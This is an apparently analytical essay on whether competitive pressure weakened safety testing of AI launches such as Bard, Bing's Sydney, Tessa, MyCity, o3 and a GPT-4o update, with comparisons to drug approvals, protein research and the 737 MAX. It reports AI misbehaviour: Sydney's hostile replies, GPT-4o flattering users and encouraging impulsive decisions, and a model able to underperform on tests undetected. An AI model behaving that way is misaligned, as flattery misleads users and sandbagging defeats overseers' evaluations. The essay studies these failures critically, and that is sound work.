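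The most detailed account is Insurance Journal's *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a reprint of a Bloomberg investigation that drew on 18 current and former workers and internal documents. Google scored products' readiness in several categories. At a meeting in December, Jen Gennai, who led AI governance, said that engineers still had to reach 100% on child safety. She suggested that a score of "80, 85 percent, or something" on fairness, Google's term for reducing bias, might be enough for a launch.

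Google announced its chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023, a day before Microsoft presented a new version of its Bing search engine with a chatbot built in. An advertisement for Bard showed it wrongly crediting the James Webb Space Telescope with the first picture of a planet outside the solar system, a mistake anyone could have caught by looking up the answer. Shares in Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in value on 8 February.

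Staff were already objecting. One employee wrote in an internal group that month, "Bard is worse than useless: please do not launch", and nearly 7,000 people viewed the message. Employees who tried Bard before its release said its instructions for landing a plane would regularly lead to a crash, and its scuba diving advice could cause serious injury or death. In March, members of Gennai's team concluded in a risk evaluation that Bard was not ready. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that she overruled it. Google opened Bard to users in the United States and Britain on 21 March, through a waiting list.

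Gennai said the decision wasn't hers alone. By her account, she added to the reviewers' list of risks and passed the analysis to a group of senior leaders, who approved a "limited experimental launch" with stronger safeguards and disclaimers. Her statement confirms that leaders went ahead after a negative evaluation, but the claim that she overruled the evaluation herself still depends on anonymous sources.

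Google's own staff found serious faults in Bard before the public did, and the company launched it anyway. It is less certain whether Google broke a standard. Two employees told Bloomberg that ethics reviews were almost entirely voluntary for most products, and some staff thought Bard had been through enough checks and was safer than competing chatbots. A limited launch with warnings can also be a reasonable response to known risks. But when Google called Bard an "experiment", it told users only that Bard might be wrong, not that its reviewers thought Bard could cause harm. Users would have needed to know that for the launch to count as an open waiver.

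The pressure almost certainly came from rivals. The code red came within weeks of one rival's release, and Google announced Bard a day before another's event. *Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (Frimpong, 2026) uses the term "ethics suppression" for reviews that formally continue but lose their influence over decisions. The fairness threshold is a good example, because Google kept the score but was willing to accept a lower one.

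The code red also had defenders inside the industry. Gaurav Nemade, a former Google product manager who had worked on its chatbots, told Bloomberg that he saw "some positive changes" from it. Another former employee said engineers had previously struggled to get access to Google's most advanced models. Some of what Google removed may have been needless delay.

### Bing, and the warnings from India

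At Bing's launch on 7 February, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said a race was starting and the company would move fast. Mollman (2023) wrote that the speed of the rollout caught Google off guard. Microsoft let users in gradually from a waiting list. Within a week, some were reporting "unhinged" and argumentative replies (Pringle, 2023). Then the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose published a long conversation in which the chatbot called itself Sydney, said it loved him and claimed he was unhappily married.

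Microsoft tested Bing before releasing it. Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023) describes red-teaming of GPT-4, the OpenAI model behind the chatbot, from late summer 2022, and several more rounds on Bing itself. Engineers also built a program that acted as a user, and had GPT-4 label the resulting conversations for harmful content. But the company says it learned only during the preview that very long chats could go wrong. In a post about the first week, *The new Bing & Edge*, it said the trouble arose in chats of 15 or more questions.

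Microsoft then limited users to five turns per conversation and fifty a day, as Windows Central's *New Bing's 'Sydney' personality was secretly in testing for years by Microsoft* reports. It later raised the conversation limit to six. These caps were crude, but they reduced the problem without a new model, so Microsoft could have imposed them at launch and loosened them as it learned more.

Microsoft's technology chief, Kevin Scott, said such faults were "impossible to discover in the lab". Fortune (2023) reported that statement alongside a complaint from India. On 23 November 2022, 11 weeks before the launch, a user, Deepa Gupta, had posted on Microsoft's support forum that a chatbot called Sydney had become rude and replied, "you are irrelevant and doomed". Willison (2023) pointed out in *This AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving* that the post appeared a week before ChatGPT came out.

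The complaint had no effect. In *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft’s rogue chatbot ‘Sydney’*, Matsakis (2023) found that another user had asked Microsoft to remove or fix the bot, and that the customer service representative on the forum did not seem to know what the complaint was about. Mikhail Parakhin, the executive in charge of Bing, at first said that Sydney had run in several markets for a year with "literally zero negative feedback of this type". He later acknowledged that his team had missed some cases.

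Microsoft had been testing a chat feature in India since late 2020, using earlier models, so engineers could not have predicted from the complaint exactly how the 2023 version would behave, but they did have a reason to check. The trial had a limited audience, as a staged release should, but nobody connected the users' reports with the decision to expand.

#### The review that Microsoft skipped

At least part of the Indian trial did use an early version of GPT-4. Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint Deployment Safety Board to review new models before release. Microsoft says its review process dates from 2021. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Roose (2024) that Microsoft had run the test without the board's approval. A Microsoft spokesman at first denied that the test had used any OpenAI model, but after the article appeared he confirmed that Bing had mixed in some results from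 an early GPT-4 and that the board had approved the tests only afterwards.

This is some of the best evidence of a skipped check in any of the cases. The company had written the standard itself, a former employee described the breach under his own name, and the company confirmed it after first denying it. Further support came in 2026. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* summarises a New Yorker investigation that reported OpenAI had advised against the test. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reports that Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee, testified about the same incident in that lawsuit. She said the model itself was not a great risk, but that the company needed safety processes it could rely on as the technology became more powerful.

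The reason for skipping the review is unknown. Microsoft ran the test in 2022, possibly before ChatGPT was released, so the race that followed ChatGPT may not have been a factor. The team might also have thought the trial was too small to need approval.

The evidence of haste concerns the February launch instead. TheWrap's *Microsoft Ignored OpenAI’s Warnings of Fast-Tracking AI Tech Into Bing (Report)*, which relays an account in The Wall Street Journal, says that OpenAI urged Microsoft to integrate its technology more slowly. Some Microsoft employees had also worried that ChatGPT would draw attention away from Bing. In March, according to The New York Times, the Microsoft executive Sam Schillace wrote in an internal email that worrying about problems the company could fix later was an "absolutely fatal error in this moment". Because the email came after Bing's launch, it is evidence of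 the mood at Microsoft but not of why the company chose that date.

Bing's launch was closer to a staged release than Tay's was. It had a waiting list, and Microsoft changed the product daily in response to what it saw. But Microsoft published no condition for stopping, and it kept adding users while it worked on the problem.

### Tessa and MyCity: no rival in sight

Bing's insults mostly upset or amused people. A chatbot built for a single subject can do more damage if its users have good reason to trust it on that subject.

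The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), a US charity, offered a chatbot called Tessa to help people avoid eating disorders. Researchers had written its replies in advance and tested it in a randomised trial of 700 women at risk, with good results. In spring 2023, NEDA announced that it would close its helpline, whose staff had recently voted to form a union. Days before the closing date, the activist Sharon Maxwell reported that Tessa had advised her to count calories and eat 500 to 1,000 fewer a day. Such advice can make an eating disorder worse. NEDA took Tessa down almost immediately.

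NPR and other outlets reported that Cass, the company that ran the software, had added generative AI in an upgrade the year before. NEDA said it hadn't known about the change, while Cass said its contract allowed it. The trial's good results therefore applied to a version that people no longer used. Asking the upgraded chatbot a few questions about losing weight would probably have exposed the fault.

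The most likely reason Tessa was not tested after the upgrade is confusion over who was responsible for testing it. The reasons given for the helpline's closure don't explain the missing test. NEDA cited rising demand and legal liability, and staff suspected retaliation against the union. Either would be a reason to rely more on a chatbot, although NEDA said Tessa was not a replacement, and Tessa had already been online for more than a year.

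New York City launched its MyCity chatbot in October 2023 to answer questions from business owners. In March 2024, the news site The Markup reported that it had told users that employers could take a share of workers' tips and that landlords could refuse tenants with housing vouchers. Both are illegal in the city. Mayor Eric Adams left the chatbot online as a pilot and argued that new technology has to go into real use before anyone can fix its problems. His successor, Zohran Mamdani, said in January 2026 that he planned to scrap it.

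New York City had no competitor for the business owners MyCity served. Adams had presented the chatbot alongside a wider plan for AI in city government, so the pressure to launch may have been political, but nobody has published evidence that he or his staff shortened a test. The chatbot may simply have been easy to launch. A city lawyer could have written 100 common questions with known answers in a day or two, and the rules on tips and vouchers would have been obvious topics to include.

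### A later launch with testimony about testing

The best evidence for a more recent comparison concerns o3, which OpenAI put into ChatGPT in April 2025. According to Storyboard18, eight people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that testers had recently been given only a few days for safety checks. Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) reports that OpenAI had previously allowed months. The Decoder reported that a member of OpenAI's safety staff had conceded that the schedule for an earlier model, GPT-4o, was compressed, but insisted that all the tests took place.

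The testimony about o3 gives more direct evidence of how long testing took than the Bard material does, but weaker evidence of what happened to the results. Eight anonymous sources agree that testing time for o3 was short. For Bard, there are internal messages, a named executive and a negative evaluation that leaders considered before launching. The dangers also differed. Google's testers worried about false and harmful answers, while campaigners worried that shorter tests of models like o3 could miss an ability to help with biological weapons, which a company can't responsibly leave its users to discover.

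We can learn much less from a bad result after launch. In October 2026, the campaign group Common Sense Media called ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk because it had failed in five areas (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*). That suggests OpenAI could have found the faults with similar tests of its own, but it isn't evidence that the company shortened any of its tests.

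### When only public use will do

Microsoft vice president Yusuf Mehdi told Axios in February 2023 that "you can't build the perfect product in a lab," a remark quoted in *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights. He was right about some faults. Testers would need about 300,000 conversations to have a 95% chance of finding a failure that occurs in one conversation in 100,000, but a million users might run into it on the first day. Users also do things that designers don't expect. In the Bing chatbot's first week, Microsoft found people using it for "social entertainment", which the company had not fully foreseen.

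Simulated conversations, by contrast, could have exposed the hostile replies. If one long conversation in 100 turned hostile, 300 simulated conversations of twenty turns each would have had a 95% chance of producing at least one hostile conversation. Microsoft already had a program that could hold such conversations. Testing for the faults in the other chatbots would have been no harder.

| Fault | Modest test that could have found it |
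|---|---|
| Tay repeated racist statements | Ask hostile testers to make it offensive |
| Bard gave dangerous advice on flying and diving | Staff trials, which did find it |
| Bing turned hostile in long chats | Simulate chats of 15 or more questions |
| Tessa recommended cutting calories | Ask about losing weight after the upgrade |
| MyCity misstated the law | Ask 100 questions with known answers |

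Hindsight may make these tests look more obvious than they were before the launches. That excuse is weakest for Bard and Bing, because Google's staff and Microsoft's users had described the faults in writing beforehand. It is also fairly weak for Tessa and MyCity, because they failed on the subjects they were built to handle.

Public testing is easiest to defend when a wrong answer does little harm and users can recognise it. Most people could see that Bing's declaration of love was absurd and close the window. But a shopkeeper asks MyCity about the law because they don't know the answer, and someone with an eating disorder may welcome advice that will hurt them. Such users are poor at reporting faults, so a developer who relies on their complaints will learn less and do more harm.

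## Does competition itself weaken testing?

Many of the companies that tested too little had rivals, but that doesn't show that the rivals were the reason. Competition weakened a developer's testing only if the developer would have tested more thoroughly with no rival close to releasing a similar product and everything else the same. Nobody can observe what would have happened in that case, so the evidence has to come from comparisons.

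### What else could explain weak testing

An inexperienced team may not know which tests it needs. A company may skip a test because no regulator asks for it, or because poor managers ignore warnings. The known cases may also be unrepresentative of launches in general, since people mostly look for skipped checks after something goes wrong.

These explanations predict different patterns. If inexperience is to blame, a company's testing should improve from one launch to the next, whatever its rivals do. If regulation is too weak, companies across the whole market should do little testing, including those with no competitor. If managers are at fault, companies facing the same rival should differ in how much they test. If competition is responsible, the same company should test less when a rival is close than when it has none.

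The most useful comparison would follow one company through many launches, including those that went well. Suppose a company plans 12 weeks of testing for each of ten products, but completes an average of 11 weeks for the five without a rival and seven weeks for the five with one. If the managers and regulator were the same throughout, the four-week difference would be fairly good evidence that competition shortens testing. Competition might not explain all of it, though, because a market that attracts rivals also attracts investors, who have their own reasons to hurry. No AI company appears to have published figures like these.

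The proposed causes can also combine. Weak regulation gives a company no reason to hurry, but it lets a company that is already hurrying skip a test. So evidence of weak regulation doesn't rule out competition as a cause.

### People playing an AI race

Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han recruited 471 people online for *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* and analysed the choices of 338. The participants played in pairs under the same rules, each acting as a company developing a technology. In every round, each player chose Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe also earned 1.4 points more in that round, whatever the opponent did. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round. The player in front at the end won 100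 points, and tied players shared them.

At the end, a player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose all their points. The chance of a setback was the group's maximum risk (10%, 60% or 90%) multiplied by the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe. In the 60% group, for example, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in a third of rounds had a 20% chance of losing everything.

Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main predictions in advance, and the data did not support them. People in the 90% group chose Unsafe about as often as people in the 60% group, and a separate measure of risk appetite did not predict people's choices. The 10% group, which the researchers added later, chose Unsafe more often than the others, by about a third of a standard deviation.

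The findings about rivals come from analyses the researchers had not planned. Among players who had just chosen Safe, the odds of switching to Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe. When both had just chosen Safe, each step a player was behind raised the odds of switching by about 34%. A player with a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe when level would therefore have a 57% chance when one step behind.

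The result about falling behind is narrower than the paper's title suggests. It is barely statistically significant, and it is not significant if the analysis leaves out players' first-round choices. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, those in front were instead estimated to be slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again. When the researchers allowed for some pairs being more reckless than others, the odds ratio for the opponent's choice fell from 1.8 to 1.3, and neither that effect nor the effect of falling behind was significant at the 5% level.

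The scoring also made a small lead very valuable, more so than in most real markets. If both players chose Safe for nine rounds, each would finish with 59 points. If one chose Unsafe just once, that player would finish half a step ahead and take the whole prize, with only a 10% chance of a setback even in the 90% group. The player's expected score would rise to 99.

Every player had a rival, so the experiment can't show how people would have behaved without one. The players also knew the exact risk, and only they could be hurt by it. A company, by contrast, has to estimate the danger, its engineers may object, and much of the harm may fall on other people.

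### Drug reviews before a deadline

Studies of drug approvals use real decisions, but the pressure they examine comes from deadlines, not rivals. A 1992 law led the FDA to adopt target times for reviewing new drugs, which became six months for priority reviews and ten for standard ones. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) found that decisions pile up just before the deadlines. If officials rush those decisions, the drugs they approve should have more safety problems later.

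Harvard professor Daniel Carpenter had reported such a pattern in 2008, but the FDA then found mistakes in his data. According to Fierce Pharma's *Study reaffirms safety flags for last-minute meds*, he corrected them and still found a difference. Of 88 drugs approved close to the deadline, 15% later had a severe safety problem, meaning they left the market or received a boxed warning, the most serious kind on a US drug label. Among 226 other drugs, 5% did. That is about 13 drugs in the first group and 11 in the second, so reclassifying a few could change the result considerably.

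Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli reanalysed the 2012 study in *Time Enough for Safety*. They wrote that it contained clear errors and left out obvious confounding variables, and that after they fixed both, the link was "neither robust nor statistically significant". The same three researchers and two colleagues (Schick, Miller and colleagues, 2017) later examined 219 drugs in *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals*. They found that how close an approval came to the target date predicted neither boxed warnings nor safety withdrawals, as Mezher (2017) reports in *Priority Review Drugs Have Higher Likelihood of Getting Boxed Warning After Approval*. The researchers were FDA officials, so their agency had a stake in the answer. Their 2017 data included only 11 withdrawals and 30 new boxed warnings, too few to rule out a moderate effect.

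Downing, Shah and colleagues reached a different result in the same year, according to the abstract in katheride's *Many Drugs Face Safety Issues After FDA Approval*. They followed 222 drugs and biological treatments approved between 2001 and 2010, and also counted the FDA's safety announcements, for a total of 123 events. Products approved near the deadline had 1.9 times the rate of later safety events (range of uncertainty 1.2 to 3.1). But products reviewed in under 200 days had less than half the rate of the others, so the quick reviews were evidently not careless. Straightforward drugs may pass quickly while difficult ones take until the deadline, in which case drugs approved near the deadline would look worse even if nobody rushed.

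Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, avoided part of this difficulty by studying dates unrelated to how hard a drug is to assess. Regulators in several countries approve far more drugs in December than in other months. In the United States, approvals also rise in the week before Thanksgiving, and in China, Japan and South Korea they rise before Lunar New Year. Cohen and colleagues suggest that officials want to finish pending work before these dates. Drugs approved in December had about 20% more reports of adverse effects than comparable drugs approved at other times.

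Cohen and colleagues also tested other explanations. The December drugs were no more novel than the rest, and adjusting for the size of the US market did not remove the difference. To check whether companies timed their riskiest applications for a December review, they looked at US drugs whose target dates fell in December and found no more adverse effects than for other drugs. This makes strategic timing unlikely, but it also raises a doubt about the main result, because if December reviews are lax, drugs due in December should also have had more adverse effects, unless regulators decided few of them on time.

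Together, the drug studies make it plausible that a deadline can weaken a safety review, though researchers still dispute how large the effect is. The studies don't show that competition weakens review, because the FDA has no rival trying to approve the same drug first.

### Scientists racing to publish

The best evidence about competition comes from structural biology, where researchers work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. More than one team may work on the same protein without seeing the others' progress, and the first to publish gets most of the credit. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, found that teams that lose such a race receive 21% fewer citations.

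Researchers deposit protein structures in the Protein Data Bank, a public database that scores how well each structure fits the experimental data. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) used those scores to compare careful work with hurried work. They estimated each protein's potential by predicting how many citations its structure would receive, using only facts that scientists could have known before they started. They then compared proteins at the 90th percentile of potential with proteins at the 10th.

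Proteins with high potential were 60% more likely to be the subject of a race than those with low potential. Scientists finished their structures more than two months sooner, and the quality was about 0.7 standard deviations lower. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average high-potential structure was worse than about three-quarters of the low-potential ones. The comparison avoids the selection problem in the AI cases because the database contains both good and bad work.

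Difficulty alone doesn't seem to explain why structures of important proteins were lower in quality. Hill and Stein adjusted for complexity, which made little difference. They also looked at publicly funded groups whose mission was to deposit a wide range of structures. These groups cared less about being first, and only about 20% of their structures ever appeared in a journal, compared with more than 80% of other researchers'. Difficulty should have affected both kinds of researcher equally, but quality fell more steeply as potential rose among the scientists who were competing to publish.

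Hill and Stein surveyed scientists in several fields and randomly varied how much competition they believed a project faced. Those who believed it was very competitive said they would work faster and do fewer quality checks. The AI race game lacked this kind of comparison, although the survey measures only what people say they would do.

The damage was mostly temporary. Other researchers later produced better versions of many structures, but this has cost an estimated $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion since 1971, more than it would have cost the first teams to work more carefully.

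The effect could be larger or smaller in companies than in university laboratories. A company may lose far more than a fifth of its sales by coming second, which strengthens the incentive to rush. But it may also be sued if its product hurts someone, a risk that a scientist who publishes a blurry structure doesn't face.

### Aviation and the 737 MAX

Competition doesn't always weaken testing. For *The Flight to Safety-Critical AI*, Hunt (2020) interviewed aviation experts and found that the industry was adopting AI slowly, with limited evidence of a race to the bottom on safety and some evidence of a slow race to the top. Hunt attributes this to strict regulators, companies' liability for accidents, and the sharing of accident data across the industry. Gupta (2020), in *Research summary*, notes that the industry tries AI first in uses where safety is less critical.

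The University of North Dakota's *What the AI industry could learn from airlines on safety* (2025) describes how anyone working in aviation can report problems, not only accidents, anonymously and without punishment. Safety scientists combine the reports with other data to look for warning signs before a crash. The university puts the risk of dying as a passenger on a US airline at less than 1 in 98 million.

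Interviews can't separate these causes, and an industry can be slow to adopt AI without being cautious. An aircraft maker may be willing to rush but still leave out learning software because nobody knows how to certify it. An industry that launches few AI products also has few opportunities to cut corners on them.

The Boeing 737 MAX is a harder case for Hunt's explanation, because the same protections were in place. Airbus announced a more fuel-efficient version of its A320 in 2010, and Boeing responded with the MAX the following year. The new engines changed how the aircraft handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, and false readings led it to push the nose down repeatedly before the crashes of October 2018 and March 2019. The congressional investigation listed pressure to compete with Airbus among the causes, while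 none of the AI cases has an official finding of a competitive motive.

Each of Hunt's three protections was weaker than it looked. Boeing employees did much of the certification work for the regulator, and managers at the regulator overruled some of its engineers. The prospect of lawsuits did not lead Boeing to fix the design before launch. Accident data became available only after the first crash, and most airlines kept flying the MAX until the second, more than four months later.

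MCAS followed fixed rules and did not learn from data, so the crashes don't contradict Hunt's finding that aviation was slow to adopt AI. But the crashes show that a regulated industry can still cut corners when a rival moves first. Boeing and Airbus had been competing for decades by then, so rivalry alone can't explain why the checks failed on this aircraft, and weak oversight also mattered.

Rinehart (2026) argues in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment* that competition has made AI safer. Rinehart says the pressure to release new models has given companies powerful incentives to build better tools for alignment, which means making a model behave as its developers intend. That is plausible where customers can tell a well-behaved model from a bad one. But a company could improve those tools and still cut a month from its testing, particularly if it would have spent that month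 testing for rare dangers that customers never see.

### The AI cases compared

The table compares the main AI cases with the 737 MAX. Its grades reflect only how strong the evidence is that pressure caused the weak check in each case.

| Case | Source of pressure | Check cut or missing | Grade of evidence for the reason | Alternative explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber's test cars | Fear of closure; being behind Waymo | Second operator | Company's own statement on running more cars; anonymous testimony on fear of closure | Saving money; confidence in the tests |
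| Cruise | Growth targets | Possibly a review of earlier incidents | Inference | Poor safety management |
| COVID-19 scan programs | Public emergency | Checks on the data | Inference | Careless habits from before 2020 |
| TruDi | Marketing | Accuracy standard, allegedly | Allegation in a lawsuit | The AI may not have caused the injuries |
| Hiring tools | Unknown | Evidence that scores predict job performance | Inference | Little legal duty; few customers ask |
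| Google's Bard | ChatGPT and Bing | Reviewers' negative evaluation, which leaders set aside | Internal documents, seen by journalists | Leaders thought a limited launch was safe enough |
| Bing's trial in India | Unknown | Safety board's approval | None | The team thought the trial was too small to need it |
| Tessa and MyCity | No rival | Simple questions on the main subject | None | Unclear responsibility; poor test design |
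| Boeing 737 MAX | Airbus | Regulator's independent scrutiny | Official finding | Weak oversight; cost-cutting |

Bard is the only AI case in the table with good evidence that a rival's product led a company to weaken a check. Uber was behind a competitor, but the pressure there seems to have come mainly from fear of closure. The high recall rate among publicly traded makers of medical AI is also weak evidence that competition weakens testing, since investor pressure is only one of several possible explanations.

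Structural biology therefore provides good evidence that competition can weaken testing, and Bard and the 737 MAX show how this can happen inside a company. There is much less evidence that competition is the main reason AI companies test too little. Tessa and MyCity failed without a rival, and vendors of hiring tools may have skipped validation simply because nobody required it. We also don't yet know how much testing a typical AI company gives up when a competitor approaches.

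A researcher could begin to measure competition's effect on testing with three facts about each launch: how much testing the company planned, how much it completed, and whether a rival announced a similar product in the meantime. Rivals' announcements are already public, but companies would have to release their test plans and records of completed tests, including those for launches that went well.

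## How long general-purpose models are tested before release

Outsiders can't compare the launches of general-purpose models with the test plans, which they don't have, but there is some evidence about timing. Staff have described how long they had to test particular models, and companies have announced delays, cancelled a release and rewritten their safety rules. Some of this evidence suggests that testing has shrunk, and some suggests that companies have become more willing to hold back a release.

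### What developers test

Testers look for dangerous capabilities, weak safeguards against misuse, and faults in the model's own conduct. To test for hacking ability, for example, they switch off the safeguards and see whether the model can break into a simulated company network. Then they switch the safeguards back on and try to trick the model into helping with an attack, which is known as jailbreaking. To test its conduct, they give it an ordinary job, such as fixing a bug, and check whether it changes only the files it has permission to change and reports truthfully what it did.

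OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company tested new models in spring 2025. Automated tests covered skills such as mathematics and coding. Safety tests dealt mostly with malicious users, and a bad result could block a launch. For its most capable models, OpenAI also tested for help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, and staff and outsiders attacked the model. It tested for deception and false statements too, but used those results more to track progress than to block launches. Experienced staff chatted with each new version to judge whether it seemed right, in what they called "vibe checks". Finally, a small number of users tried it in an A/B test, which compares a new version with the old one.

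By September 2026, how a model behaves had become a more important part of testing. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks from the company's own work, in which GPT-6 Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor. OpenAI had also begun to require a behaviour test before its own staff could use such a model, because a model with access to a company's computers can do damage before any customer sees it.

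Outside testers get different levels of access. Some are hired to attack a model for a short time, while Anthropic has begun working with "embedded evaluators", whose access resembles an employee's, according to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* by its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026). Outside testers aren't always fully independent. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) reports concern that some evaluators have close ties to the industry and share its investors and funders.

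### From six months to a few days

GPT-4 had six months of safety testing, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, which summarises the Financial Times investigation of April 2025. That fits Microsoft's account of red-teaming the model from late summer 2022, since OpenAI released it in March 2023. But some of this testing came after the public had started using the model, because Microsoft's Bing chatbot was running on GPT-4 five weeks before the official release, and part of the trial in India had used an early version before that.

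OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. Unnamed employees told The Washington Post that the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. This suggests that leaders had fixed the date first and expected the tests to fit it, but it doesn't prove that they would have ignored a bad result. A member of OpenAI's safety team conceded that the schedule was compressed but said the team completed every test.

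By April 2025, testers had only days to evaluate OpenAI's o3. People involved told the Financial Times that the tests had become less thorough and lacked resources, and that OpenAI wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI.

One of their complaints can be partly checked against OpenAI's own documents. OpenAI had committed to specialised tests for misuse, such as help with biological weapons. These tests can involve fine-tuning, which means training the model further on custom data, to see how much more dangerous a determined misuser could make it. They are expensive and need outside experts. According to the Financial Times, OpenAI had run them only on older, less capable models. The safety report for o3-mini, another recent model, mentioned a fine-tuned version of GPT-4o that could solve one biological task, but gave no such result for any newer model.

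If the sources are right, OpenAI cut corners to keep up with rivals by scaling back a check it had promised to make. The safety report supports the claim that OpenAI scaled back the check, but the evidence of the motive comes from anonymous sources. OpenAI responded that no standard requires fine-tuning tests, that it follows best practice, and that it documents its methods openly.

A former technical employee also objected that OpenAI tested "checkpoints", versions of a model that engineers are still changing. OpenAI said the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models.

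### Can automation make up the lost time?

OpenAI replied mainly that automated tests had made the process more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, who leads its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

In the simple launch model, a test cut from 26 weeks to one removes as much danger only if it works 26 times as fast. Automation can easily speed up some tests that much. A person who can write and grade 100 questions a day needs 100 working days for 10,000 questions, while a program might need an afternoon. The Astra simulation ran 54,000 tasks, too many to do by hand. If a particular kind of misbehaviour never appeared in them, its rate is probably below one in 18,000 by the rule of three, at least on tasks like OpenAI's.

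Other tests gain much less. A biologist still needs time to judge whether a model's instructions would work in a laboratory, and testers who fine-tune a model on custom data must collect the data first. Engineers also need time to fix any problems found and test again.

OpenAI's reply, as The Decoder reports it, doesn't compare the faults that automated and human testers find. Later evidence points to some limits of automated testing. OpenAI found that Astra, when instructed to underperform in a test, could do so undetected. A model that hid its abilities without being asked could distort the results of an automated test of 10,000 questions as easily as one of 100, though OpenAI's finding doesn't show that Astra does this.

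Automation can also repeat a single mistake very quickly. On 22 September, OpenAI (2026) corrected Astra's scores on a set of health questions in its safety report because it had misconfigured the test. The error had no known consequences, but people had been using the model since its launch 19 days earlier.

OpenAI's reply is convincing for known faults that a program can recognise, but unproven for dangers that take an expert to judge. Automation also doesn't help with faults that nobody has thought to test for, and OpenAI ran into one the same month.

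### The update that flattered users

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions, behaviour that OpenAI calls sycophancy.

The update combined several changes that had each looked useful when engineers tested them separately. One rewarded the model in training for the kinds of reply users had marked with a thumbs-up. People often like to hear that they are right, so this could encourage flattery. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the part of the training that had been limiting it.

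The automated tests generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said it "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and didn't name sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, although staff had already been discussing the risk and its published rules for its models discouraged it. The company gave the test results more weight than the expert testers' concerns and released the new version.

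By Sunday 27 April, it was clear the update had gone wrong. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day.

OpenAI then added tests for sycophancy to its launch process. It also promised to treat deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence was testers' judgment and the A/B test looked good. In some cases, volunteers would try a new version before everyone else. OpenAI had not announced this update because it expected the change to be subtle. It said it would announce small updates in future and explain their known limitations.

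OpenAI's account doesn't mention a deadline or a rival. A company has little reason to disclose either, but without evidence of time pressure, this was a mistake rather than corner-cutting. The warnings were also much vaguer than those about Google's Bard.

A longer A/B test would not have helped, because even ten times as many users would only have measured more precisely how much people enjoyed being flattered. A better test would have given the model the same bad business plan twice, once from someone proud of it and once from someone with doubts, and compared the replies. Running a few hundred such pairs would have taken very little time.

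The update also weakens OpenAI's defence of testing checkpoints. Its engineers had tested each change separately, and the fault seems to have come from combining them. A checkpoint nearly identical to the final model may therefore behave differently in important ways, and only testing the final version can rule that out.

OpenAI could withdraw the update within days because GPT-4o ran on its own servers, but it can't recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. In July 2025, a week before the planned launch, it postponed its first open-weight model in years to run more safety tests and review "high-risk areas", and gave no new date. Aidan Clark, its head of research for the model, wrote, "This one can't be deprecated," as quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025).

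### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic had gone further than most developers in promising to pause. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, defined capability levels and the safeguards each required. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company would pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level.

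Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that commitment. Firstpost reports that Anthropic told Business Insider the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told TIME it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

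Companies rarely name competition as their reason for relaxing a safety rule. Barkett and colleagues treat a policy change prompted by rivals as a sign of eroding standards. But Anthropic changed a promise about future models, and there is no evidence that it shortened a test as a result.

Its argument also has some support from Gan's model, in which slowing down alone achieves much less than a common rule. The new policy, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), also kept some checks. It provides for published risk reports and sets out how outside experts will review them.

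Anthropic waived its standard openly, announcing the change and giving its reasons. But the waiver makes later decisions harder to judge, because the company can now go ahead with a model whose safeguards would have been inadequate under the old policy without breaking a promise. Outsiders also have to track which version of the policy applied to which model, since Anthropic had issued three more versions by the end of May.

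### OpenAI withholds GPT-6.1 Astra

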